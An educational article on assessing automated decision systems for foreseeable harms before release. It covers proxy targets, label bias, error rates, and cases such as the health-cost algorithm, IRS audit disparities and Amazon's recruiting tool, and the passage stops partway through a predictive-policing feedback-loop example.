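# Algorithmic risk assessment before deployment: finding foreseeable harms in training data, representation and objectives

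## What is checked before release and where harm enters

Algorithmic risk assessment before deployment means examining an automated decision system before an organisation uses it on real cases. Assessors try to work out whom the system is likely to harm, and how, while the organisation can still change the design or drop it. An automated decision system is software that makes or materially influences decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a visit from a fraud investigator. It may be a short formula or a large language model.

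*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60% of the US population lives in places where judges consult a statistical risk tool when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) includes two examples of systems that did serious damage. A Dutch system for detecting childcare-benefit fraud disproportionately targeted low-income families and minorities and led to wrongful accusations. Australia's "robodebt" system miscalculated social security overpayments and was used to pursue people for the money.

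Because the definition above includes the words "materially influences", it covers a hiring tool that shapes the shortlist, even if a person makes the final decision. Canada's defence department once applied a narrower test. *Assembling Accountability*, a study of impact assessments by the research institute Data & Society, reports that the department decided it need not submit an assessment for a hiring-diversity application because the software did not make the "final" decision on a candidate.

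### A benefit agency's model, stage by stage

In a hypothetical case, a housing-benefit agency receives far more claims than its investigators can check and wants a model to rank the claims so that investigators open the most suspicious files first.

The agency cares about fraud, which means knowingly taking money one has no right to. Fraud is the *construct*. No database holds it, since nobody can record a claimant's intent directly. The agency therefore picks a *target*, a recorded quantity that the model can learn to predict. It chooses whether an investigator recorded an overpayment. This target is a loose proxy, or stand-in, for fraud, because an overpayment can also result from an honest mistake or a clerk's typing error.

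The *labels* are the values of the target in past cases, here a yes or no for each claim that somebody investigated. Claims that nobody investigated have no label. The *sample* is the set of past cases that the developers use for training and testing, for example ten thousand investigated claims, mostly from cities where the agency has offices.

The developers fit a *model* to the sample, which turns the features of a claim (rent, household size, changes of address) into a score. Baumann writes this step as Ŷ = f(X), where X is the features and Ŷ is the prediction of Y, the true value of the target, which nobody knows at the time of the decision. The agency then sets a *threshold*, τ. Under the simplest rule, it flags every claim that scores above τ and no others.

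The *human decision* comes last. An investigator who sees the flag may open the file, suspend the payment at once, or do nothing. Liu and colleagues want prediction, decision and outcome kept separate for this reason. They cite a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool suggesting programmes for jobseekers, which the caseworkers largely ignored. In a fraud team, the bigger worry is probably the opposite, that investigators will treat a score as proof of fraud.

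Harm can enter at any of these stages, but four routes recur:

- The target: a model that predicts overpayments will send investigators after families whose only misfortune was a clerk's error.
- The records: if investigators used to open more files on foreign-born claimants, they found more overpayments there, and the model will reproduce their habit as if it were a difference in conduct.
- The coverage of groups: rural claimants, with few cases in the sample, may get scores that are little better than guesses.
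- The fairness measure: an agency that checks only whether it flags equal shares of women and men can pass its own test while wrongly flagging many more women.

Harms that enter by different routes need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imagined engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces. She collects more pictures of women, and performance on women improves. Her colleague has a model that rarely rates women as suitable job candidates. He also collects more data on women, but the model's ratings don't change. His labels were human ratings of candidates, used as a proxy for actual qualification, and more ratings from the same source carried the same prejudice.

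Suresh and Guttag list six sources of harm, including the use of one model for groups that need separate ones and the misuse of a system after release. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms, keeps much of their scheme and describes how a tool meant to assist staff can gradually come to make decisions by itself.

Some harms involve no error. Data & Society gives the example of facial recognition, where a false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, but a system that matches every face correctly can still frighten people away from a demonstration. Similarly, the benefit model could identify overpayments perfectly and still do harm if the agency stops a family's rent money over a trivial sum.

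### Counting right and wrong predictions

To see how often the model errs, the agency runs it on, say, 100 past claims that the developers kept out of training and compares the model's flags with what investigators recorded.

| | Model flags the claim | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpayment recorded | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| No overpayment recorded | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 22 | 78 | 100 |

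Three rates come from this table. Each divides by a different group of people, which is where most confusion starts.

- The base rate is the share of claims for which the predicted outcome is true: 20 / 100 = 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people *without* the outcome whom the model wrongly flags: 8 / 80 = 10%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people *with* the outcome whom the model misses: 6 / 20 = 30%.

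A model with a false positive rate of 10% can be wrong in more than one flag in ten. Here, 8 of the 22 flagged claims, or 36%, were flagged wrongly. Overall accuracy can mislead too. The model is right in 86 cases out of 100, but a model that never flagged anybody would be right in 80.

Published figures need the same care. Liu and colleagues cite an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used hospital warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, which is its false negative rate. It also raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, but this is not its false positive rate because it includes patients the model flagged correctly.

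Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. If the agency lowers it until the model flags 40 claims, the model might catch 18 of the 20 overpayments. The false negative rate would drop to 10%, but 22 of the 80 blameless claimants would face an investigation, a false positive rate of 27.5%. Deciding which threshold is better requires a judgment about how much an investigation harms the person being investigated.

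Totals can also hide a gap between groups. Suppose the 100 claims come from 50 women and 50 men, and each group has 10 recorded overpayments, of which the model misses 3. Of the 8 wrong flags, 6 fall on women and 2 on men. The overall false positive rate is 10%, but the rate is 6 / 40 = 15% for women and 2 / 40 = 5% for men. (A real test would need far more claims to establish such a difference reliably.) Sex is a protected characteristic, an attribute on which the law restricts discrimination. So is race, which was at issue in the best-known real case of this kind. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, wrongly classed Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants, as Baumann recounts. Whether a given gap is acceptable depends on the organisation's fairness criterion, a measurable condition on how results may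 differ between groups.

A model can score well on every rate in the table and still flag the wrong people, because the rates measure only how well its predictions match the target. For example, a claimant whom a clerk overpaid by mistake counts as a correct flag.

### When a harm is foreseeable

A harm is foreseeable if its mechanism is known and the organisation can obtain evidence, before release, that the mechanism is at work in its own system. The clerk's error meets both conditions because the mechanism is plain and the evidence is in the agency's files. Somebody can read 200 past cases with a recorded overpayment and count how many trace back to the agency itself. If 70 do, the model is treating the agency's own errors as examples of fraud in over a third of these cases.

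Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments*, name the usual evidence for an assessment before release: earlier uses of similar systems, measurements in a test environment, and records of how the developers designed the system. A benefit agency today can learn from the Dutch and Australian cases that wrongful accusations are a foreseeable harm.

Other harms are harder to foresee. Credit scores began as a tool for lenders, but Watkins and colleagues point out that landlords now use them to vet housing applications and insurers use them to calculate premiums. A developer could have guessed that scores would spread, but no test at the time could have shown how far or with what effect. Advocates of assessment after release argue that the effects hardest to predict are likely to be the most important ones to observe. That is a good reason to monitor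 a system after release, but an agency still needs to read the 200 files beforehand.

Evidence also has to apply where the system will run. Organisations often buy systems that a vendor developed for another population or task, and Liu and colleagues warn that many of these organisations cannot rely on the vendor's figures to predict local performance. Before switching on a sepsis alarm, a hospital can compare the alarm's alerts with the records of its own past patients.

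### Assessment, audit and monitoring

People use "audit" and "impact assessment" loosely, sometimes for the same thing. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) separates them largely by timing. The people who build or commission a system carry out a risk assessment before deployment, with access to the system's unpublished details. A bias audit typically comes afterwards, when researchers or journalists test one suspicion about a live system by comparing its inputs and outputs. Regulators may inspect the whole system for compliance, and researchers may evaluate its effects on a population. Organisations also need to monitor a running system by measuring it repeatedly, because both software and populations change.

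Pre-release assessments and outside audits use some of the same techniques, and a provider can run a bias audit on its own product before selling it. An outside audit comes only after release. In the Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software that Microsoft, IBM and Face++ were already selling to classify faces by gender, and found that it misclassified darker-skinned women most often. A repeat of the test a year later found that all three companies had released new versions, with error rates for that group down by 17.7 to 30.4%.

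### From environmental statements to algorithms

Since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, US federal agencies have had to prepare a statement of a major project's environmental effects before approving it. Data & Society describes a 2014 case in which an oil company, Anadarko, wanted to drill dozens of gas wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants, who surveyed air, soil, water and wildlife and compared the plan with a smaller one and with no drilling. The Bureau of Land Management published the statement, took public comments and then decided on the permit. The company paid for the study, but the Bureau, a separate body that could refuse the permit, judged it.

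Privacy specialists borrowed the method. Clarke (2004) traces privacy impact assessment to the 1980s and counts environmental statements among its precursors. *Privacy impact assessment* (Clarke, 2009) dates the wider use of these assessments from the mid-1990s. The European Union's 2016 data protection regulation made a related assessment compulsory for high-risk processing of personal data.

Data & Society credits the legal scholar Andrew Selbst with one of the first discussions of impact assessment for algorithms. In 2017 he proposed impact statements for predictive policing. The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, followed with a full procedure for public agencies. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) asked each agency, before committing to use a system, to disclose it, assess it for inaccuracy and bias, invite public comment and set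 out how outside researchers would get access. They wanted the procedure to cover donated systems as well as purchased ones. The data company Palantir had given its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council.

Canada's federal government then introduced a version, an online questionnaire that computes a level of risk, and a 2019 bill in the US Congress proposed assessments for large companies. But in 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK found no published case study of either the Canadian or the AI Now procedure in use.

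### Who carries it out

Three parties can carry out the assessment. The provider, which develops the system, has the training data and design records. The deployer, which uses the system, knows its own clients and staff but may know little about the model it has bought. An outside reviewer has no product to defend but may get access to very little.

Data & Society holds that an organisation that assesses itself is not really accountable, however careful its tests, unless an external body can question it and impose consequences. That seems right about accountability, though a careful internal test can still catch a bad target. External review also has limits. Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, observes that an assessment depends on expertise and information that only a project's creators have, which leaves firms with considerable discretion whatever the rules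 require. In the benefit example, a reviewer can learn which claims the vendor trained on and how the agency's clerks record overpayments only if the vendor and the agency open their files.

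## Choosing what the system predicts

The housing-benefit agency chose recorded overpayments as its stand-in for fraud. It could have chosen convictions for benefit fraud or the sums it later recovered, and each choice would send investigators to different people. Convictions are closer in meaning to fraud, but they are few and depend on whom the agency decided to prosecute. Recovered sums would steer investigators towards claimants who can afford to repay.

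The UK's welfare department made the same choice as the imaginary agency, according to *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026). It used inaccurate claims as its proxy for fraud, which mixed honest errors with deliberate ones. Independent investigations later found that the system's errors were unevenly distributed by age, disability and other attributes.

### Accurate for every group and still harmful

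Suppose a health insurer wants to offer extra care to its sickest members. It has no direct record of sickness, so it predicts what each member will cost next year. Members of group A cost $2,000 a year for each illness. Members of group B cost $1,500, because they find it harder to get to a doctor and so receive less treatment for the same illness.

Suppose the insurer's model predicts every member's cost to the dollar. A group A member with a score of $6,000 has three illnesses, while a group B member with the same score has four. If the insurer helps everyone who scores $6,000 or more, a group A member with three illnesses gets help, but a group B member with three illnesses scores $4,500 and gets none.

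No accuracy check will reveal this, even one run separately for each group, because such checks compare predicted costs with actual costs. In symbols, with R for the score, C for cost and H for the number of illnesses, the model satisfies

E[C | R, group A] = E[C | R, group B],

which means that people with the same score have the same average cost in both groups. The insurer needs the same equation with H in place of C. The first equation implies the second only if both groups spend the same per illness. A more accurate model wouldn't help, since it would only reproduce the difference in spending more faithfully.

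### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before software developers did, because they cannot observe intelligence or depression directly either. They call the property construct validity. For a predictive system, it is the degree to which the system predicts the construct that the organisation intended. Construct validity has several parts, and a target can be strong on one and weak on another. An assessor can judge much of a target's validity by asking simple questions about how the target gets recorded.

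One question about a predicted event is what has to happen before it enters the database, and whether that happens equally often for everyone. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) begins its 11 questions for health models with a version of this one, and applies the checklist to four models that predict whether a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days. All four raised concern on this question. A readmission shows that a patient used a hospital, which depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and what the local hospital can offer. A very sick patient who stays at home counts as a success. Similarly, a diagnosis enters the record only if somebody tests for the disease.

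The assessor should also ask whose past judgments the target repeats and what else it measures. The agency's overpayments, for example, also reflect clerks' mistakes. (The next section covers labels distorted by past decisions.) It also helps to ask whether a different target, equally easy to defend, would select different people. If so, choosing the target is a policy decision, and the organisation should recognise it as one.

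A target can be a fair measure of risk and still be a poor guide to whom an intervention will help. The people at highest risk may not benefit most from help, though organisations often assume they will. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts, which suggested that the system had weak or no effects on students' success.

Finally, the construct may be the wrong one. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, point out that construct validity tests whether a measure captures what it claims to capture, not whether anyone should pursue that thing. A model could measure expected hospital spending very well, but no statistic will settle whether a hospital should ration nurses by expected spending.

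### Health costs in place of health needs

The insurer example above simplifies a real case. US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to find candidates. Such tools score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had its scores, inputs and objective, as well as the patients' later health records, a combination that outside researchers rarely get.

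The data came from one large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The tool uses a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including diagnoses, medications, costs, age and sex, but not race. It predicts total medical spending in the current year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for the programme. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

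The researchers compared Black and white patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups would have been about equally ill. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

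Yet the tool predicted costs well. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so a developer who checked the cost predictions for racial bias would have found almost none. The gap appeared when the researchers compared patients with the same number of chronic conditions instead of the same score. In that comparison, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year.

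Everyone in the sample had insurance, so lack of cover does not explain this. The researchers suggest that poorer patients have more trouble with transport, childcare and time off work, and that race also affects care directly, through patients' trust and doctors' perceptions. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor. Those who saw a Black doctor took up noticeably more preventive care.

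The researchers ran a simulation to estimate the effect on places in the programme. They compared the white patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

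The 46.5% is a benchmark, not a working model's performance, because the swaps used illnesses recorded for the year being predicted. To see what a real model could do, the researchers trained three new ones at the same hospital, using the same method without race and changing only the target. The table gives results for patients in the top 3% of each model's scores, measured on cases kept out of training.

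| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

In a like-for-like comparison, the better target therefore raises the figure from 14.1% to 26.7%. This is nearly double, though well short of what the simulation might suggest. The model trained on chronic conditions captured a smaller share of total costs, but almost as large a share of the avoidable costs, which are the ones such a programme can hope to prevent.

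Doctors' judgment corrected only a little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have made that share 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%. An organisation that relies on its staff to make up for a bad target should probably expect a small effect.

The researchers contacted the tool's maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method.

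This replication confirms that the bias exists nationally among commercially insured patients, which partly answers the objection that the study covered a single hospital. The 46.5%, the results for the retrained models and the figures on doctors' choices still come from one site, where the mix of patients and the local pattern of care may be unusual. The measure of illness counts only diagnosed conditions, so if Black patients see doctors less, it probably understates the gap. The researchers also adopted the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, and did not test whether the additional patients would have benefited.

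The maker could still have run the central check before release. It required a second measure of need, some data on race and a comparison at equal scores. The check may not need much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool called AEquity, which compared the same three targets on a sample of 1,024 patients, half of them Black. Its developers report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased target.

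### Which tax errors to look for

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not collect data on race, and it selects most of the audits discussed here automatically. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) estimate that the IRS nevertheless audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The final version appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

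The researchers used about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits. The data didn't include race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. They then calculated the racial gap in audit rates with two methods, one that tends to underestimate it and one that tends to overestimate it, and reported the range between the two results. North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, supported the claim that the true gap lies within that range.

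Much of the gap arose among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers that depends partly on how many children live with them. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more often than other taxpayers, but this explains only part of the gap. The IRS also audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants.

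To find out why, the researchers needed to know what audits would have found on returns that nobody had selected. They used nearly 72,000 IRS research audits of randomly sampled taxpayers. Among the credit claimants in this sample, they simulated different rules for choosing whom to audit, keeping the audit rate at the IRS's 1.45%. Some rules ranked returns by the amount of tax credit wrongly claimed, and others by all underreported tax, whatever the cause. The researchers tested each target with the true amounts, which no agency could know beforehand, and with a model's predictions.

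| How claimants are chosen | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS audits | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest credit overclaims, true amounts | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest total underreporting, true amounts | 0.74% | 1.63% |
| Largest total underreporting, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% |

Changing the target reverses the gap because the two targets find different mistakes. When the rule targeted the largest credit overclaims, 80% of the selected returns wrongly claimed a child or other dependant. These errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, and the researchers think lower marriage rates contribute, because an unmarried partner often cannot claim a child whom they help to support. When the rule targeted total underreporting, 86% of the selected returns underreported business income. The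 taxpayers who underreport the most are disproportionately not Black.

The IRS keeps its selection methods confidential, so the evidence that it targets overclaimed credits is indirect. Public documents describe its main programme for these audits as targeting them, and the simulated model with that target produces audit rates close to the actual ones. The target explains only part of the racial gap. The gap is about 60% larger when returns are selected by predicted overclaims than by true overclaims, which suggests that the model's errors also fall unevenly by race.

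Elzayn and colleagues tested whether predicting the presence of an error in a return, rather than the amount of missing tax, drives the racial gap, and found no evidence that it does. The choice does affect how audits are distributed by income. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), by some of the same researchers, reports that more flexible models of whether a taxpayer had underreported were more accurate but concentrated audits further on people with low to middle incomes. With models that predicted the amount, audits closely matched the true distribution of missing tax and brought in significantly more revenue.

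The IRS has reasons for its choice of target. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits*, the share of EITC payments that were improper rose from 24% in 2020 to 32% in 2022, although many of these were honest mistakes. Audits of credits are also cheap. Elzayn and colleagues put the average cost at $23 for a claimant without substantial business income and $370 for one with it. If the IRS switched targets and kept the number of audits constant, the cost of auditing claimants would rise nearly tenfold. The additional tax found would exceed the additional cost, but in the short term the agency would probably have to do fewer audits. An agency could instead aim for the best return on each dollar of audit cost, but in the simulations in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, that objective focused nearly all audits on people with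 lower incomes.

No law requires the IRS to prioritize credit overclaims over other errors. In 2023 it announced that it would study whether it could check more business income and deductions by mail, which would lower the cost of targeting errors in those items instead.

### Job advertisements and likely interest

The choice of prediction target can also reduce people's access to opportunities, even if nobody rates them as a risk. When an employer advertises a job on Facebook, Meta's delivery system chooses which users see the advertisement, favouring those who seem likely to respond, for instance by clicking. Predicting interest is reasonable for an advertising company, but interest follows existing patterns of who does which job. A system could therefore predict clicks equally well for women and men and still show a garage's job advertisement to few women.

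The campaign group Global Witness tested this by placing job advertisements in several European countries without asking Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook showed advertisements for mechanics mostly to men and those for typically female occupations mostly to women. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had discriminated on grounds of sex, and in October France's Defender of Rights, an independent public watchdog, reached a similar conclusion. Neither decision is binding in the way a court's is. Meta said it disagreed with the French decision.

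The test is simple enough for a provider to run before release or in a small trial. It requires a set of advertisements, neutral settings and a count of who saw each advertisement.

### Testing whether a score tracks the wrong thing

Coston offers a statistical test for discriminant validity, the part of construct validity that requires a measure not to capture things it is not supposed to measure. A depression questionnaire, for example, should predict depression better than it predicts anxiety. Similarly, a decision system's score should predict its intended outcome better than it predicts something it should not track, such as race.

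The assessor names one such impermissible outcome and one or more permissible ones, which are recorded quantities that are reasonable proxies for the construct. Every outcome must be yes-or-no. The procedure then runs as follows.

1. Take the finished model and a set of cases for which all these outcomes are on record, and set some cases aside for calibration.
2. Use those cases to convert the score into a probability for each outcome separately. A score of 7 might become a 60% chance of good grades and a 95% chance of being white.
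3. For each remaining person and each outcome, calculate the loss, a penalty that grows as the probability moves away from what was true. A common choice is log loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.
4. With one permissible outcome, subtract its loss from the impermissible outcome's loss for each person, and test whether the differences tend to be above zero. With several, rank the losses within each person and test whether the impermissible outcome ranks worse than chance would produce.

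The model passes if the impermissible outcome has a significantly higher loss. The test assumes that the model fails unless the data show otherwise. A model that does not pass may be tracking the wrong outcome, or the sample may be too small to tell. An assessor who tests several models or outcomes has to apply a stricter threshold to each, because repeated tests make it more likely that a model will pass by chance.

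Coston tried the test on data about US law students. The model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender but failed for race, which was predicted better than any of the permissible outcomes for 91% of students. A version trained specifically to hide race also failed.

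The second trial used COMPAS, the reoffending tool that ProPublica investigated. Coston tested whether its scores predict re-arrest within two years better than they predict that a defendant is under 25. The scores failed this test, and they narrowly failed the equivalent test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

The failures may partly reflect unequal base rates. In the law-school data, 93% of students are white. After step 2, a score that carries no information would give every student a 93% chance of being white and a 50% chance of above-median grades. For a white student, the loss would be −ln(0.93), or 0.07, on race and −ln(0.5), or 0.69, on grades. The score would therefore appear to predict race far better than grades for the 93% of students who are white. Coston presents calibration as removing the effect of unequal base rates, but it doesn't appear to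 remove this one. The same problem probably affects the COMPAS result for age, because being under 25 was much rarer than re-arrest among high-scoring defendants.

Comparing random pairs of people from the same data gives more convincing evidence, because the results do not depend on how common each outcome is. The law-school model gives a randomly chosen white student a higher score than a randomly chosen non-white student 89% of the time, but it gives a randomly chosen student with good first-year grades a higher score than one with poor grades only 63% of the time. This suggests that the score separates students by race better than by performance. For COMPAS, the two figures are almost equal, at 70% for re-arrest and 69% for age. Assessors who use the test would do well to report both kinds of result and to give the test most weight when the outcomes are about equally common.

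Passing the test also has limited meaning. Coston notes that a model could pass with re-arrest as the permissible outcome even if re-arrest is a poor proxy for crime. The assessor also has to know what to suspect, since the test could have exposed the health tool only if someone had named spending as something it should not track. When a model does not pass even with plenty of data, Coston advises reconsidering the target and warns against adjusting the model until the result improves.

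### When more information makes decisions worse

Developers commonly give a model every feature they have because they expect useful ones to help and useless ones to do no harm. This reasoning holds if the target is what the organisation cares about, or differs from it only by random error. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that it can fail if the target is a biased proxy.

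The main example is a model that predicts arrest as a stand-in for crime. Two hypothetical men have three past arrests each. Police make an arrest for one offence in five in the first man's district and one in ten in the second's, so the first man has probably committed about 15 offences and the second about 30. If past conduct is a guide, the first man is less likely to offend again. But any offence he commits is more likely to lead to arrest, and his past total is partly luck, so a model trained on arrests will learn to add risk for his address, which makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

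The general condition is short. Let T be the true outcome, P the proxy on which the model trains, X the features already in the model and Z the feature that developers are thinking of adding. If the model uses Z in a linear way, leaving it out gives better predictions of T whenever

E[Cov(T, Z | X)] and E[Cov(P, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

Leaving out a feature Z helps if, among people who are alike on the other features, Z goes up with the proxy P and down with the true outcome T, or the reverse. It also helps if Z is unrelated to T among those people. Developers can calculate Z's relationship with P from their data, but they usually have to make an assumption about its relationship with T, because T is missing from the records.

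The strength of the evidence differs between the researchers' two cases. For arrests, they used records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county, but had to simulate the actual offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood helped if, among people of the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again, and hurt if they were sufficiently more likely to. The simulation shows that the benefit of leaving it out depends on this assumption about reoffending, but not whether the assumption is true.

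For health care, the researchers had a measure of the true outcome. Using a synthetic version of the hospital's records released by Obermeyer and colleagues, they trained two models to predict cost. One used 150 features, including past costs and demographics. The other used only the 128 that described current health. However many places the programme had, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and it selected more Black patients. The best remedy is still a better target, but a hospital that has only cost data can reduce the harm by removing features that are more closely related to spending than to illness.

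When the true outcome is expensive to establish, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest obtaining it for a small group. This may be too few cases to train a model but enough to compare two. The benefit agency could use this method to decide whether to include a feature such as the number of times it has investigated a claimant before. An experienced investigator would read a few hundred randomly chosen claims and judge which overpayments were deliberate. The agency would then run the model on those claims with and without the feature, and keep the version that better identifies the deliberate cases.

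## Biased records in the training data

A well-chosen target doesn't help much if the records of it are distorted. The benefit agency could predict only deliberate overpayments and still get skewed predictions, because its investigators catch these overpayments more often in one group than in another. This is *label bias*, meaning errors in the labels that differ systematically between groups.

### A difference that exists only in the records

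Suppose two groups each have 10,000 claimants, of whom 1,000 commit fraud. Investigators look harder at group A, so they record 60% of its fraud cases and 30% of group B's.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| True cases | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |
| Recorded cases | 600 (6%) | 300 (3%) |
| Model's average score | 6% | 3% |

A model trained on these records rates group A as twice as risky as group B. It can do this even without data on group membership, if an address or some other feature predicts membership well enough. The developers then test the model on cases they kept out of training. The average score matches the recorded rate in both groups, at 6% for group A and 3% for group B. The test doesn't reveal the error because the records used to check the scores are distorted in the same way. If someone objects that the model flags too many people in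 group A, the developers can reply in good faith that group A has twice the base rate.

The records reveal only the product of two unknown numbers:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

Group A's recorded fraud rate of 6% could reflect a true rate of 10% with 60% of fraud recorded, 12% with 50% recorded, or 6% with all of it recorded. Group B's 3% could reflect a true rate of 10% with 30% recorded, 6% with 50%, or 12% with 25%. The same files are therefore consistent with equal fraud in both groups, twice as much in group A, or twice as much in group B. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* calls label biases "fundamentally unobservable from purely observational data". Ten times as many records would help if a group had too few cases, but here they would only make the estimates of 6% and 3% more precise. Finding the true rates requires information from outside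 the records.

### Labels that record a judgment

Many labels record a person's judgment, such as an interviewer's rating, and even a diagnosis is partly a judgment. Kulkarni and Visweswaran (2026), in *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, note that the diagnoses in clinical data can reflect a clinician's social setting or limited resources instead of standard criteria. A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce these judgments, including the prejudices in them.

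The usual example is a recruitment tool that Amazon built and abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), the original Reuters report, relied on five anonymous sources who knew the project. They said that a team had been working since 2014 on software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

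By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system's ratings of candidates for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The system marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It also favoured verbs such as "executed", which are more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to treat these terms neutrally, but had no guarantee that the models would not discriminate in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

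Dastin reports that Amazon's models learned from ten years of résumés, mostly from men, but not what label Amazon attached to each one. People often cite the case as proof that a model learned prejudice from biased hiring decisions, but this is an inference. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) offer another explanation in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*. A model that lacks information on some job-relevant quality more common in one sex can use gendered words as a stand-in, even if every label is fair. To fix the model, developers would need to replace the labels if they are biased, or add the missing information if that is the cause.

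It is also unclear whether any woman was denied a job because of the tool. Amazon said that it "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at its recommendations. Dastin's sources said that recruiters never relied on the rankings alone. The project ended partly because of the bias, but also because the tool often recommended unqualified people and its results were close to random.

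### Events that enter the records unevenly

Arrest records depend on where the police are and whom they stop, though they may look more objective than an interviewer's ratings. The effect varies by offence. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, report that the limited evidence on violent crime does not suggest that unequal enforcement is a major factor in arrests. The evidence of unequal enforcement is strongest for drug crimes. US surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, yet Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Lower-level offences make up most arrests, so a tool trained on all arrests learns mainly from the offences with the least reliable records.

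In medicine, the distortion can make a disadvantaged group look healthy. Kulkarni and Visweswaran point to hospitalisation rates, which are commonly used to measure severe illness but, like the readmission records described earlier, depend on access to care.

### Feedback loops

An organisation that acts on uneven records can keep them uneven. If the benefit agency sends its investigators where past cases are most common, they will find new cases there, and the next version of the model will learn from those. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this problem in software that tells police where to patrol, representing the software as an urn of coloured balls.

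1. A town has two areas. Each red ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime in area A, and each black ball for one in area B.
2. Every day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and send their one officer to the matching area.
3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add a ball of that colour. Otherwise the urn stays as it was.

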